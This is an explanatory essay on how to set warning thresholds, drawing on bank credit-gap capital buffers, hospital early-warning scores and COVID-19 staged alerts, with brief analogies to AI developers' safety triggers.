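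*Anchoring countercyclical capital buffers* (Drehmann, Borio and Tsatsaronis, 2011) compared possible warning signs of banking crises across 36 countries. The best was the credit-to-GDP gap, which measures how far private debt, as a percentage of national income, stands above its long-run trend. At a threshold of 10 percentage points, the gap signalled 67% of crises within the three years before they began, with a noise-to-signal ratio of 0.16. At 14 points the ratio improved to 0.13, but the gap signalled only 42% of crises.

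Drehmann and colleagues therefore minimised the ratio only among thresholds that catch at least two-thirds of crises, a compromise that Borio and Drehmann had suggested in 2009. This selects the threshold of 10 points. The two-thirds requirement rules out thresholds that rarely trigger a warning, but it is itself a judgement about how bad misses are, and it doesn't specify the cost ratio that would justify it.

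### Writing down the policymaker's loss

Alessi and Detken (2009), in *'Real Time' Early Warning Indicators for Costly Asset Price Boom/Bust Cycles*, made the judgement explicit. They gave the policymaker a loss function, a formula that adds up the harm from both kinds of error:

loss = θ × miss rate + (1 − θ) × false-alarm rate.

The weight θ (theta) lies between 0 and 1, and a higher value means more concern about misses. For any θ, the best threshold is the one with the smallest loss.

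They also asked whether the indicator is worth consulting at all. A policymaker who ignores it can never warn, which misses everything and gives a loss of θ, or always warn, which gives a loss of 1 − θ. The usefulness of an indicator is the improvement on the better of these two:

usefulness = min(θ, 1 − θ) − loss.

Alessi and Detken tested 89 indicators in 18 rich countries. They tried to predict booms in share and property prices that preceded weak economic growth, rather than banking crises, partly because there were so few crises. At a θ of 0.5, the best indicator was a global measure of private credit. It gave a signal in 82% of the quarters shortly before such a boom and in 32% of other quarters, for a loss of 0.25 and a usefulness of 0.25. At a θ of 0.2, no indicator had a usefulness above 0.03, although some had noise-to-signal ratios as low as 0.12. At a θ of 0.8, the highest usefulness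 was 0.07.

The table applies their formula to the credit-to-GDP gap, using the error rates that Drehmann and colleagues report. Losses are multiplied by 100.

| Where the line stands | Crises missed | False-alarm rate | Loss, θ = 0.15 | Loss, θ = 0.3 | Loss, θ = 0.7 | Loss, θ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never warn | 100% | 0% | 15.0 | 30.0 | 70.0 | 90.0 |
| 14 points | 58% | 5% | 13.0 | 20.9 | 42.1 | 52.7 |
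| 10 points | 33% | 11% | 14.3 | 17.6 | 26.4 | 30.8 |
| 6 points | 25% | 21% | 21.6 | 22.2 | 23.8 | 24.6 |
| 2 points | 11% | 38% | 34.0 | 29.9 | 19.1 | 13.7 |
| Always warn | 0% | 100% | 85.0 | 70.0 | 30.0 | 10.0 |

The best threshold falls from 14 points to 10 and then to 2 as θ rises, and at θ = 0.9 the policymaker does better to warn all the time. Of the seven thresholds Drehmann and colleagues list, 10 points is best for any θ between about 0.19 and 0.53. Policymakers could therefore disagree quite a lot about costs and still choose the same threshold.

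Somebody still has to choose θ. Alessi and Detken thought a θ below 0.5 was realistic for central bankers, though the financial crisis might have raised it. A central bank that misses a boom can cut interest rates and lend freely after the crash, while one that ends a boom on a false alarm faces public anger. Even a correct warning may draw criticism, because nobody sees the crash it prevented. This anger and criticism fall on the central bank, so the public might choose a higher θ. The same conflict arises when an AI developer sets its own trigger, because the developer bears the cost of every false alarm but only part of the harm from a miss.

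### Sarlin's correction for rare crises

A θ of 0.5 gives equal weight to the miss rate and the false-alarm rate, but it treats each miss as worse than each false alarm because the two rates are shares of very different totals. Crises in the data of Drehmann and colleagues came about once every 20 to 25 years. At one every 25 years, only about 12% of quarters fall in the three years before a crisis. One percentage point on the false-alarm rate then represents about seven times as many mistaken quarters as one point on the miss rate, so a θ of 0.5 counts each miss as about seven times as bad as each false alarm.

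In 2013, Sarlin, in *On policymakers' loss function and the evaluation of early warning systems*, brought the base rate into the formula:

loss = θ × base rate × miss rate + (1 − θ) × (1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate.

Now θ compares one miss with one false alarm, so 0.5 means equal costs. At a base rate of 12%, equal costs correspond to a θ of 0.12 in the older formula. The best threshold for the credit gap is then 14 points. Its loss is 11.4 on the table's scale, compared with 12 for never warning, so the indicator is almost useless to anyone who considers the two errors equally bad.

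Sarlin also expresses usefulness as a share of what a perfect indicator would achieve. At a θ of 0.5 in the older formula, the threshold of 10 points reduces the loss from 50 to 22, or 56% of the possible reduction. A further refinement weights observations by their importance to the policymaker.

After the correction, and at a base rate of 12%, 10 points is the best of the seven thresholds if a miss is about 2 to 8 times as bad as a false alarm, and 2 points is best if it is about 11 to 41 times as bad. Above about 41, a permanent warning beats any threshold on the gap. A regulator with the cost ratio of 100 from the weapons test would therefore keep the restriction on and ignore this indicator. These ratios are rough, and they make the gap look somewhat more reliable than it is, because a crisis counts as caught even if the signal was on for only one of the twelve quarters before it.

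Alessi and Detken (2014), in *On policymakers' loss functions and the evaluation of early warning systems*, replied that Sarlin's approach is hard to use for policy and not robust to small changes in the preference weight. With the credit gap, for example, raising Sarlin's θ from 0.95 to 0.98 moves the best policy from a threshold of 2 points to a permanent warning. But that small step raises the cost ratio from 19 to 49, which is a large change in how the policymaker weighs the two errors. The difficulty arises mainly because θ cannot exceed 1, so large cost ratios are crowded together near the top of the scale. A policymaker can avoid it by stating the cost ratio and the base rate separately.

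### From the credit gap to a capital requirement

Regulators use the credit gap in the countercyclical capital buffer, extra capital that banks build up during credit booms and can use to absorb losses when the boom ends. The rules come from the Basel Committee, an international group of bank supervisors, whose *Guidance for national authorities operating the countercyclical capital buffer* (2010) sets out the calculation in three steps.

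First, the regulator divides all credit to households and non-financial companies by GDP. This includes bonds and loans from non-bank lenders, so moving a loan outside the banking system doesn't lower the ratio. Second, it subtracts the ratio's long-run trend to get the gap. It estimates the trend with a smoothing method called the Hodrick-Prescott filter, using only the data available at each date. The filter lets the trend change only slowly, on the assumption that financial cycles last about four times as long as business cycles. Third, it converts the gap into a capital requirement. The requirement is zero for gaps of 2 percentage points or less and 2.5% of risk-weighted assets for gaps of 10 points or more. In between, it rises linearly, so a gap of 6 points means 1.25%.

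The Basel Committee chose the two lines by studying past crises. The lower line had to be low enough for the gap to cross it two or three years before a crisis, since banks get up to a year to raise the capital, but high enough for the gap to stay below it in normal times. The upper line had to be low enough for the buffer to reach its maximum before major crises, such as those in Japan in the 1990s and the United States in 2007.

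Nine very severe crises largely determined the thresholds. In eight of them, the gap exceeded 10 points at some time in the year before the crisis. In the ninth, Japan's, it had passed 10 earlier and then fallen back. The United Kingdom's gap was the closest to the lower threshold, averaging only 2.9 points in the third year before its 2007 crisis. A lower threshold of 4 points would have given no warning that year.

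In Britain, the gap first passed 2 points in the third quarter of 2004, when it reached 2.8 and the guide would have implied a buffer of 0.25%. By the second quarter of 2006, the gap was 9.7 points and the implied buffer was 2.4%. With a year's notice, banks would have had to hold that buffer by the middle of 2007, just before the crisis began.

In Drehmann and colleagues' results, the 2-point line catches 89% of crises with a false-alarm rate of 38%, and the 10-point line catches 67% with a false-alarm rate of 11%. The buffer ramps up between the two lines, so weak evidence has a small consequence. A false alarm at a gap of 3 points requires banks to hold an extra 0.3% of capital, whereas a single line at 2 points that triggered the full buffer would require 2.5%. The ramp also avoids the sudden jumps in treatment that banks face under PCA, and gives regulators less reason to argue about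 a fraction of a point.

Some of those false alarms were useful warnings. A signal counts as false if it comes more than three years before a crisis, or if it precedes banking strain that never becomes a full crisis. For example, the guide flagged Germany in the late 1990s, and German banks came under severe pressure in the early 2000s without a recorded crisis.

The indicator missed Germany's 2007 crisis because the banks' trouble came from abroad. The German gap was about 11 points below zero beforehand. The Basel rules address this by setting each bank's buffer as a weighted average of the requirements in the countries where it lends. Under these rules, a German bank with many American loans would have had to hold capital against the American boom.

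The Basel Committee expects regulators to calculate the guide, publish it and explain their decisions, but lets them give more weight to other evidence. The buffer therefore binds supervisors less than PCA does. But a single bank can do little to change a country's total credit, whereas under PCA it can delay recognising its own losses.

### Why regulators build the buffer slowly and release it at once

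Banks get up to 12 months' notice of an increase in the buffer, but a reduction takes effect immediately. Risks build up over years, so banks usually have time to retain profits or issue shares. But a crisis arrives suddenly, and if the requirement stayed in force, banks that had just made losses would have to cut lending to meet it, which could deepen the recession and cause more losses.

The credit gap is a poor guide to when to release the capital buffer. In Britain the gap kept rising after the crisis began, from 14 points in the third quarter of 2007 to 23.8 in the first quarter of 2009, because credit continued to grow for a while and GDP then fell. A buffer set by the gap would have been at its maximum just when banks needed to use it. Property prices often fall well before a crisis, so a rule based on them would release the buffer too early.

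Drehmann and colleagues looked for a separate release signal but found no reliable one. The best of the economic and banking indicators was a fall in credit growth below 8%, which gave few false alarms but appeared at the start of only about 43% of crises. The extra interest that companies pay to borrow rose above 2 percentage points in three of the four crises with data. But it also did so in Canada and Australia in 2007, when neither had a banking crisis, and its noise-to-signal ratio was close to 1.

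The Basel Committee therefore leaves release largely to judgement. It allows a gradual reduction if credit growth slows without damage, and recommends that regulators say how long they expect a sudden release to last, so that banks feel safe using the capital. This part does not carry over directly to AI. Regulators release the buffer because the danger has arrived and banks need their reserves, whereas pausing an AI model builds up no reserve for the developer to draw on in an emergency. More generally, the indicator that justified a restriction may be the wrong one for deciding when to end it.

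### How much 36 crises can support

The 10-point threshold caught 24 of the 36 crises, exactly two-thirds. If it had missed one more, the two-thirds rule would have selected 8 points instead. Requiring at least half of crises would have selected 12 points, and requiring three-quarters, 6. Drehmann and colleagues report that their main conclusions hold under these changes, and the credit gap may well remain the best indicator, but the choice of threshold is much less secure. The crises are not independent either. Nine of the 24 crises listed in the Basel Committee's historical table began in 2007 or 2008.

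A threshold that fits a small set of past crises may also work badly on the next one. In *Optimizing Policymakers' Loss Functions in Crisis Prediction*, Sarlin and von Schweinitz (2021) found that thresholds chosen for their past performance become unstable as new data arrive. In the working-paper version, they add that the good fit to past data comes with worse forecasts. In Alessi and Detken's study, for example, global measures of credit and of money were both among the best indicators for booms up to 2002, but only the credit measure gave persistent warnings in the boom of 2005 to 2007.

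As a remedy, Sarlin and von Schweinitz propose that the policymaker fix a probability threshold in advance from preferences alone, as the formula for placing the line allows, and use the data only to estimate the probability of a crisis. In their simulations and real-world tests, this made thresholds more stable and improved forecasts. The rule suits AI developers, who have even fewer disasters to calibrate on, because they can agree on an acceptable probability before seeing a model's results. They still need a believable estimate of the probability, which is just as hard to get from so few past events.

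Another objection is that the trend is hard to estimate in real time. Edge and Meisenzahl (2011), in *The unreliability of credit-to-GDP ratio gaps in real-time*, compared the US gap as it would have been estimated at each date with the estimate from the full data. The revisions were as large as the gap. They came mostly from the filter used to estimate the trend rather than from corrections to the published figures. The filter can't separate a temporary boom from a lasting rise in the trend until later data arrive. In late 2001 and mid-2003, the real-time gap would have been high enough to trigger a buffer, but the final estimate was not. Edge and Meisenzahl calculate that these false signals could have reduced lending by a large amount after the 2001 recession, although loan rates would have risen only modestly.

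The best reply is that a warning sign only has to separate dangerous periods from quiet ones, and needn't match a later estimate of the trend. The hit rates for the gap already come from trends that use no future data. This defence is only partial, because most of those tests use revised figures rather than the ones available at the time. Alessi and Detken's study has the same limitation and also optimises its thresholds with hindsight. The journal version (2011) has a more modest title, *Quasi real time early warning indicators for costly asset price boom/bust cycles*.

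Other indicators may do better than the credit gap. Gonzalez, Marinho and Lima (2017) examined 34 countries and found signals with lower noise-to-signal ratios by focusing on the growth of credit relative to GDP. Drehmann and Tsatsaronis, in *The credit-to-GDP gap and countercyclical capital buffers*, accept that many criticisms of the gap have merit, but argue that some mistake the purpose of the buffer, which is to protect banks from the results of a credit boom, or the role of the guide, which is a starting point for a decision. This answers the objection that the gap is imperfect, but it also means that the thresholds alone cannot make regulators act.

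### Relying less on the warning

Regulators can also reduce the harm from a false alarm. The consolidated Basel guidelines, published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), include a sectoral buffer that applies to only one kind of lending, such as home loans. A false alarm about housing then does not restrict business lending, so regulators can act on weaker evidence.

More recently, some national regulators have adopted a positive neutral buffer, which requires banks to hold some extra capital even when credit growth looks normal. Regulators can release this buffer after a shock that no credit indicator could have predicted, such as a pandemic. This is a partial version of the "always warn" row in the table, which does best when misses are very costly and the indicator is mediocre. Banks bear the cost in every quiet year, but a small standing buffer costs less than the full one,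 and regulators can still add to it when the gap widens. An AI developer could similarly keep its cheaper safeguards on at all times and use the trigger only to decide on the expensive ones.

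## Hospital early-warning scores: one extreme reading or a combined total

Bank regulators set the countercyclical buffer mainly by one indicator, the credit gap, whereas nurses on a hospital ward have several. Every few hours they measure a patient's pulse, breathing, blood pressure and other vital signs, which are often abnormal before a patient collapses. Some hospitals call for help when any one reading is extreme, and others score each reading and call when the total is high enough. Researchers have compared the two rules on millions of sets of readings, so the evidence is much firmer than the evidence from 36 banking crises.

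### Calling criteria and the National Early Warning Score

Many hospitals, especially in the United States and Australia, give staff a list of extreme values, such as a pulse below 40 or above 120 beats a minute. Any one of these single-parameter calling criteria is enough to call a medical emergency team to the bedside. Staff can also call the team simply because they are worried about a patient.

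British hospitals mostly use a total. The Royal College of Physicians, a professional body for doctors, published the National Early Warning Score (NEWS) in 2012 and revised it as NEWS2 in 2017. NHS England now requires acute hospitals and ambulance services to use it, according to the systematic review *Does the use of National Early Warning Scores (NEWS or NEWS2)* (2026). A nurse gives each measurement between 0 and 3 points, depending on how far it is from normal. These are the lines in the Royal College of Physicians' *National Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2* (2017):

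| Measurement | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points | 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaths per minute | 12–20 | 9–11 | 21–24 | 8 or fewer; 25 or more |
| Oxygen saturation of the blood | 96% or more | 94–95% | 92–93% | 91% or less |
| Extra oxygen | no | | yes | |
| Systolic blood pressure (mmHg) | 111–219 | 101–110 | 91–100 | 90 or less; 220 or more |
| Pulse (beats per minute) | 51–90 | 41–50; 91–110 | 111–130 | 40 or less; 131 or more |
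| Consciousness | alert | | | newly confused, responding only to voice or pain, or unresponsive |
| Temperature (°C) | 36.1–38.0 | 35.1–36.0; 38.1–39.0 | 39.1 or more | 35.0 or less |

Some patients with chronic lung disease have a separate oxygen scale, because their doctors aim for a lower saturation.

The total runs from 0 to 20. At 1 to 4, a nurse assesses the patient and decides whether to do more. At 5 or 6, a ward doctor or specialist nurse must review the patient urgently, and at 7 or more, a team with critical-care skills makes an emergency assessment. The nurse also takes measurements more often as the total rises, from at least every 12 hours at 0 to at least every hour at 5, as the Royal College of Physicians' *Chart 4* (2017) sets out.

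NEWS2 is a hybrid rule that combines the total score with a separate trigger for a score of 3 on any single measurement. A patient with a pulse of 135 and otherwise normal readings has a total of only 3, but the nurse must inform the medical team and start hourly measurements. Staff can also escalate at any score if they are concerned.

The college objects to relying on extreme values alone mainly because a patient can reach a total of 12 without scoring 3 on any measure. Someone who is alert but takes 22 breaths a minute, has an oxygen saturation of 93% on extra oxygen, a blood pressure of 95, a pulse of 120 and a temperature of 39.5 °C scores 2 on six lines of the table. A rule that required a 3 would miss this patient, who is at very high risk.

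### Counting signs

The effect of combining indicators is easiest to calculate when they are all equally good. Suppose an AI developer has five indicators, each of which fires in 70% of dangerous cases and 5% of harmless ones. Suppose also that they are independent within each group of cases, so one indicator firing doesn't change the chance that another will. Combining correlated indicators would help less.

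If each indicator fires with probability p, the probability that exactly j of the five fire is

C(5, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(5 − j),

where C(5, j) is the number of ways to choose j indicators from five. A one-strike rule misses a dangerous case only when all five stay silent, which happens 0.3^5 = 0.2% of the time. Its hit rate is therefore 99.8%. But a harmless case passes only if all five stay silent there too, so the false-alarm rate is 1 − 0.95^5 = 22.6%.

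Requiring two signs instead of one removes the alerts for cases in which exactly one sign fires, which are 2.8% of dangerous cases and 20.4% of harmless ones. The table shows the results for 1,000 cases, 2% of them dangerous, counting each false alarm as a cost of 1.

| Rule | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Dangerous cases missed (of 20) | Harmless cases stopped (of 980) | Total cost if a miss costs 100 | Total cost if a miss costs 1,000 |
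|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single indicator | 70% | 5% | 6.0 | 49 | 649 | 6,049 |
| One of five | 99.8% | 22.6% | 0.05 | 222 | 227 | 270 |
| Two of five | 96.9% | 2.3% | 0.6 | 22 | 84 | 638 |
| Three of five | 83.7% | 0.1% | 3.3 | 1 | 327 | 3,263 |

Combining the indicators gives a better test, because requiring two of five produces fewer misses and fewer false alarms than relying on a single indicator. Escalating on any one of the five instead catches another 0.57 dangerous cases per 1,000 but also stops another 200 harmless ones. Two of five is the best count when a miss is between about 8 and 350 times as bad as a false alarm. Above that range one of five is better, and below it three of five is better.

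The one-strike rule does badly because one indicator firing is mildly reassuring when the other four don't. An indicator is 14 times as likely to fire in a dangerous case as in a safe one (0.7/0.05), and about 0.32 times as likely not to fire (0.3/0.95). If only one of the five fires, the combined likelihood ratio is 14 × 0.32^4, or about 0.14. This lowers the probability of danger from 2% to about 0.3%, because a dangerous case would usually set off three or four indicators. If two fire, the probability rises to 11%, and if three fire, to 85%.

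### From counts to weighted totals

Real indicators are seldom equally good, and a count ignores the difference. The rule for placing the line deals with this directly. When indicators are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply, and taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum:

log(combined likelihood ratio) = log(LR₁) + log(LR₂) + … + log(LRₙ).

The best composite rule is a weighted total. The points for each reading are the logarithm of how many times likelier that reading is in a dangerous case than in a safe one, and the developer escalates when the total exceeds the logarithm of the cutoff. In the five-indicator example, each indicator adds 2.64 points if it fires and subtracts 1.15 if it doesn't, so the total depends only on how many fire.

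The college set its points by adjusting an earlier score's weights using clinical opinion, rather than calculating them this way. The points still behave roughly like logarithms over the range that matters most. Jarvis, Kovacs and colleagues (2015), in *Aggregate National Early Warning Score (NEWS) values are more important than high scores*, examined 942,887 sets of readings from 45,678 stays at a hospital in Portsmouth, England. Between totals of 3 and 5, each extra point roughly doubled the risk that the patient would die, have a cardiac arrest or need unplanned intensive care within 24 hours.

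If the points can validly be added, a 3 on one measurement should be about as worrying as a 1 on each of three. Jarvis and colleagues found that patients whose total of 3 or 4 included a single 3 were at somewhat higher risk than others with the same total, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The exact weights may matter less than one would expect. In *Can binary early warning scores perform as well as standard early warning scores*, Jarvis, Kovacs and colleagues (2015) simplified 36 scores so that each measurement earned either 0 or 1, hoping to reduce the mistakes staff make when adding up points. On more than 1.5 million sets of readings, only the standard NEWS outperformed the simplified NEWS, although the simplified version could have created much more work. This is encouraging for AI developers, who have too few disasters to estimate weights from but could still count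 warning signs.

The same formula shows when one sign should trigger escalation alone. Suppose the developer adds a sixth sign that appears in 20% of dangerous cases but only 1 in 1,000 harmless ones, which gives it a likelihood ratio of 200. If it appears and the other five don't, the combined ratio is about 0.63, above the cutoff of 0.49 for a 2% base rate and a cost ratio of 100. The best rule is then to escalate when two of the five ordinary signs appear or when the rare one does. So a sign belongs on a hybrid rule's short list if it almost never appears in harmless cases, even if it is also absent from most dangerous ones.

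### Testing the rules on patient records

In 2013, Gary Smith and four colleagues carried out the first large evaluation of NEWS, comparing it with 33 other early-warning scores on 198,755 sets of readings from 35,585 admissions to one hospital. The Royal College of Physicians reports that NEWS was the best at identifying patients who would die, have a cardiac arrest or need unplanned intensive care within 24 hours, and that it did so with the fewest alarms.

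NEWS had an advantage in this comparison because its developers had used the same database. It has since done well elsewhere. *Modifications to the National Early Warning Score 2* (2025), a review of attempts to improve the score, cites a 2023 evaluation in which NEWS2 matched or beat 36 other scores in 120 of 123 patient groups.

The best evidence on whether to use a combined total or one extreme reading comes from Smith, Prytherch and colleagues (2016), in *A Comparison of the Ability of the Physiologic Components of Medical Emergency Team Criteria*. They applied NEWS and 44 published lists of calling criteria to 2,245,778 sets of readings from 103,998 admissions. A NEWS total of 7 had a hit rate of 44.5% and a false-alarm rate of 2.6%. The lists' hit rates ranged from 20% to 71%, and their false-alarm rates from 1.5% to 28.5%.

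Some lists caught more patients than a NEWS total of 7, but they all raised more false alarms. On an ROC graph, all 44 lists lay below the NEWS curve, so a hospital that wants to catch more patients would do better to lower its NEWS threshold than to switch to calling criteria. Smith and colleagues tested only the vital signs on the lists, not triggers such as staff concern, which hospitals can use with either system.

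Jarvis and colleagues studied the hybrid rule in the original 2012 version of NEWS, which called for a doctor when a patient had either a score of 3 on any one measurement or a total of 5. Adding the single-3 rule to the total would have raised calls in Portsmouth from 220 to 307 a day, an increase of 40%. The share of serious outcomes with a warning in the preceding 24 hours would have risen from 93.6% to 96.3%.

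That amounts to one more patient caught about every 11 days, with nearly 1,000 extra calls for each. If a call takes a doctor 15 minutes, catching each additional patient takes about 240 hours of doctors' time. The rule might still be worthwhile if an early visit usually saved the patient, but nobody has shown that it does.

These figures also reflect repeated testing. When Jarvis and colleagues picked one set of readings at random from each stay, a total of 5 caught only 70.5% of the outcomes. The 93.6% comes from actual practice, where nurses took an average of about 20 sets of readings per stay and one high total in the last 24 hours was enough. When any single positive result is enough, repeating a test increases both hits and false alarms. A developer who tests a model this way at many points during training should expect the same.

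The college changed the rule in 2017, largely because of this study. A single 3 still requires an urgent review by a ward doctor, but it now counts as low to medium risk, below a total of 5. Jarvis and colleagues suggested keeping single triggers but setting their thresholds at more extreme values. A total of 5 carried about four times the risk of a total of 3 from one measurement, so a score of 3 is usually too mild for the short list of single triggers. Very low temperature may be an exception, since it predicted cardiac arrest better than a total of 5 did.

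These results warrant caution. Staff may have noticed patients with one alarming reading and treated them early, which would make such a reading look less dangerous than it was. The Portsmouth studies also come from a single hospital, and some of the researchers had helped to develop NEWS or had financial ties to the company whose software recorded the readings.

A more recent Belgian study, which had no such ties to NEWS, also found the single-3 rule burdensome. Baeyens, Haegdorens and colleagues (2025), in *Validation and performance of a geriatric early warning score (GEWS)*, followed 511 frail older patients in three hospitals and looked for deterioration within 12 hours. They were testing their own rival score, which uses different cutoffs for older patients and adds pain as a measurement.

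| Rule | Alerts | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Share of alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEWS total of 5 or more | 523 | 30.3% | 3.3% | 36.5% |
| NEWS total of 5 or more, or any single 3 | 879 | 35.7% | 6.6% | 25.6% |
| Geriatric score of 5 or more | 459 | 36.2% | 2.3% | 49.7% |

The single-3 rule doubled the false-alarm rate and added about nine false alerts for each extra correct one. That ratio is much lower than the one in Portsmouth, but the two are not directly comparable because Baeyens and colleagues counted sets of readings instead of patients, and about nine in ten of their events were urgent treatments, such as antibiotics, rather than deaths or transfers to intensive care. Their own score caught as many events as NEWS with the single-3 rule while producing about half as many alerts. Choosing better cutoffs for these patients therefore achieved more than adding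 a trigger did.

The case for acting on a single sign comes from a US veterans' hospital near Chicago, where staff call for help when a patient shows any one of 14 signs. In *A single early warning signs (SEWS) system*, Gazmuri, Bieber and colleagues (2025) reviewed 182 calls. Only 10 of the patients had a NEWS total of 7 or more, yet 122 patients moved to a higher level of care, including 58 to intensive care. The hospital had 0.8 cardiac arrests per 1,000 admissions, while 101 veterans' hospitals in an earlier study had between 1.4 and 11.8.

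These results don't establish that triggering on one extreme reading is better than using a combined total. The study had no control group and included only patients who had triggered a call, so it can't show how many patients the list missed. It also appears to have counted NEWS points only for the signs that prompted the call. One measurement adds at most 3 points, or 5 with extra oxygen, so few patients could have reached 7 this way.

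Gazmuri and colleagues have a strong point about what NEWS leaves out. Nearly half of the signs that prompted calls had no equivalent in the score, and the second most common was staff concern about the patient's condition. Changing the weights can't account for signs that the score doesn't include. This supports pairing the total with a short list of signs it can't capture.

### When staff don't respond to the alarm

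An accurate alarm helps a patient only if someone responds. *Introduction of the medical emergency team (MET) system* (Hillman, Chen and Cretikos, 2005) reported the MERIT trial, which randomly assigned 12 Australian hospitals to introduce emergency teams with calling criteria and 11 to carry on as before. Over six months, the hospitals with teams made more emergency calls but did no better on the combined rate of cardiac arrests, unexpected deaths and unplanned admissions to intensive care.

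The commentary *Do medical emergency teams improve the outcomes of in-hospital patients?* offers two explanations. The trial may have been too small to detect a benefit, and staff called the team for only a minority of the patients who met the criteria. The second matters especially for trigger design, because a trigger's actual hit rate is its theoretical hit rate multiplied by the share of alarms that people act on.

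MERIT compared calling criteria with ordinary care, so it doesn't show whether a combined total would have worked better. According to *Unplanned transfers from wards to intensive care units* (2025), systematic reviews and randomised trials haven't found a clear clinical benefit from NEWS or similar combined scores either. The large studies of patient records show how well a rule predicts deterioration, but not whether using the rule prevents it.

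Frequent false alarms can weaken staff's response to alarms, a problem known as alarm fatigue. *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework* (2026) reports that conditions are worst in intensive care, where devices produce about 820 alarms per patient per day and more than 80% require no action. In interviews for *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue in intensive care nursing* (2025), one nurse described silencing a repeated alarm without checking the patient. Another recalled a colleague who missed a sudden fall in blood pressure because the alarm was off.

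*AF among Nurses Working in Neonatal and Paediatric Intensive Care Units* (2024) cites evidence that alarm fatigue increases as the share of false alarms rises from 30% to 70%. *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* (2021) notes that US regulators have attributed deaths to alarm fatigue. Much of this evidence comes from nurses' own accounts, and a bedside monitor is far noisier than a ward score, let alone a trigger that halts work on an AI model. The evidence establishes that people respond less when most alarms are false, but not how quickly their response declines.

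Even a small decline in how often people act on genuine alarms can change which rule is best. In the five-indicator example, one strike produces 222 false alarms per 1,000 cases and two of five produces 22. Suppose that every 100 false alarms reduce the share of genuine alarms that people act on by one percentage point. One strike then loses most of its advantage in catching danger, and the cost ratio needed to justify it rises from about 350 to about 1,200. If the reduction is 1.4 points or more per 100 false alarms, one strike catches no more dangerous cases than two of five, so no cost ratio can justify it.

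Part of the harm from a false alarm therefore grows with the harm a miss would do, so high stakes don't always justify a more sensitive trigger. In the Portsmouth figures, the single-3 rule caught about 3% more patients, but that gain would have disappeared if the extra calls had made doctors too slow to help 3% of the patients it flagged.

Hospitals can reduce the problem by requiring a smaller response to weaker signs. Baeyens and colleagues recommend that after a single score of 3, the nurse should measure all the vital signs again straight away and call a doctor if the new total is high enough. The single 3 is then the first stage of a two-stage trigger, and most false alarms take up a few minutes of a nurse's time.

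## Pandemic alert stages: different lines for tightening and relaxing

Deciding when to reopen a city's schools and restaurants is hard because reopening may restart the epidemic that the closures slowed. During the COVID-19 pandemic, many governments used staged alerts, which tied each level of restrictions to an indicator such as infections or hospital admissions. Few explained how they had chosen the thresholds. Austin, Texas, is an exception, because its advisers calculated the thresholds from a stated objective and published the method, including the rules for relaxing restrictions.

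### Austin's first plan

In *Timing social distancing to avert unmanageable COVID-19 hospital surges* (2020), Duque, Morton and colleagues designed a trigger for the Austin area, which has about 2.2 million people. Their plan had two states, lockdown and relaxed. They assumed that transmission would be 90% lower in lockdown than before schools closed in March 2020, and 40% lower in the relaxed state.

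The indicator was the number of COVID-19 patients admitted to hospital each day, averaged over seven days to smooth out chance variation and the weekly reporting cycle. Admissions depend less on test availability than case counts do, and they rise sooner than deaths.

To choose the lines, Duque and colleagues simulated the epidemic. Their model divided residents by age and medical risk and moved them from susceptible to exposed, infectious, and recovered or dead, with some passing through hospital. They fitted it to local hospital data from March and April and ran 300 random simulations up to September 2021. They looked for the lines that gave the fewest expected days of lockdown while keeping the chance of exceeding hospital capacity, about 3,240 beds, at or below 1%.

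This objective minimises the cost of restrictions while capping the probability of a bed shortage, without assigning a cost to the shortage itself. Officials may find a cap easier to agree on than a cost ratio, but the cap still implies a ratio, since a stricter cap generally means more days of lockdown.

The best rule was to lock down if admissions passed 80 a day before the end of September 2020, or 215 a day after that. By then, so many simulated residents had recovered and become immune that another wave would subside without a lockdown.

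The city needed only one sign to tighten but two to relax: admissions had to fall back below the same line, and the total number of COVID-19 patients in hospital had to be below 60% of capacity. Duque and colleagues added the second condition because admissions can drop while the wards are still quite full.

| Policy | Expected days of lockdown | Expected deaths | Hospital capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
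| Lockdown throughout | 555 | 81 | not exceeded |
| Optimised trigger | 135 | 2,929 | not exceeded |
| No lockdown after 1 May 2020 | 38 | 2,957 | exceeded by 80% |

The last row leaves out the extra deaths that overcrowding would cause. Even so, the trigger was clearly not designed to minimise deaths, as Duque and colleagues acknowledge. Its objective was to avoid a hospital collapse with as little lockdown as possible, and it met that objective. A trigger set at 50 admissions a day would also have protected the hospitals, but with more than 150 extra days of lockdown.

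The lines were especially sensitive to the assumption that people at high medical risk would cut their exposure by 95%. If they cut it by only 80%, the best lines fell to 30 and 110 admissions, lockdown lasted 346 days and expected deaths more than doubled.

### Four stages and a winter surge

In *Design of COVID-19 staged alert systems to ensure healthcare capacity*, Yang, Sürer and colleagues (2021) extended the method to four stages: blue, yellow, orange and red. They counted a day in each stage as ten times as costly as a day in the stage below, so one red day cost as much as 1,000 blue ones. They switched the capacity limit from hospital beds to intensive care because intensive care would fill up first. At the time, Austin's hospitals estimated they could treat 331 COVID-19 patients in intensive care, and Yang and colleagues required 95% of simulations to stay within that limit.

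The best lines were 10, 20 and 120 admissions a day. The city would tighten when the seven-day average rose above a line and relax when it fell below the same line, but it had to stay in each stage for at least two weeks. Yang and colleagues compared this rule with four others on 300 new simulations, running from October 2020 to September 2021.

| Rule | Median days in red | Chance of exceeding intensive-care capacity |
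|---|---|---|
| Four stages, optimised for intensive care | 14 | 2.7% |
| Two stages, optimised for intensive care | 65 | 1.7% |
| Four stages, optimised for all hospital beds | 0 | 20% |
| French rule (share of intensive-care beds occupied) | 39 | 38% |
| Harvard rule (new cases per 100,000 people) | 42 | 0% |

The middle stages cut the time spent in red by about seven weeks, because milder restrictions slowed the epidemic before it reached the top line. The French rule did worse than the optimised one on both measures. Intensive-care beds fill late in a surge, so a rule based on them starts lockdown late and has to keep it in place longer. *Impact of Social Distancing Measures on Coronavirus Disease Healthcare Demand, Central Texas*, an earlier modelling study of the same city, projected that delaying the first stay-home order by two weeks would bring the peak forward by four weeks and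 leave too few intensive-care beds.

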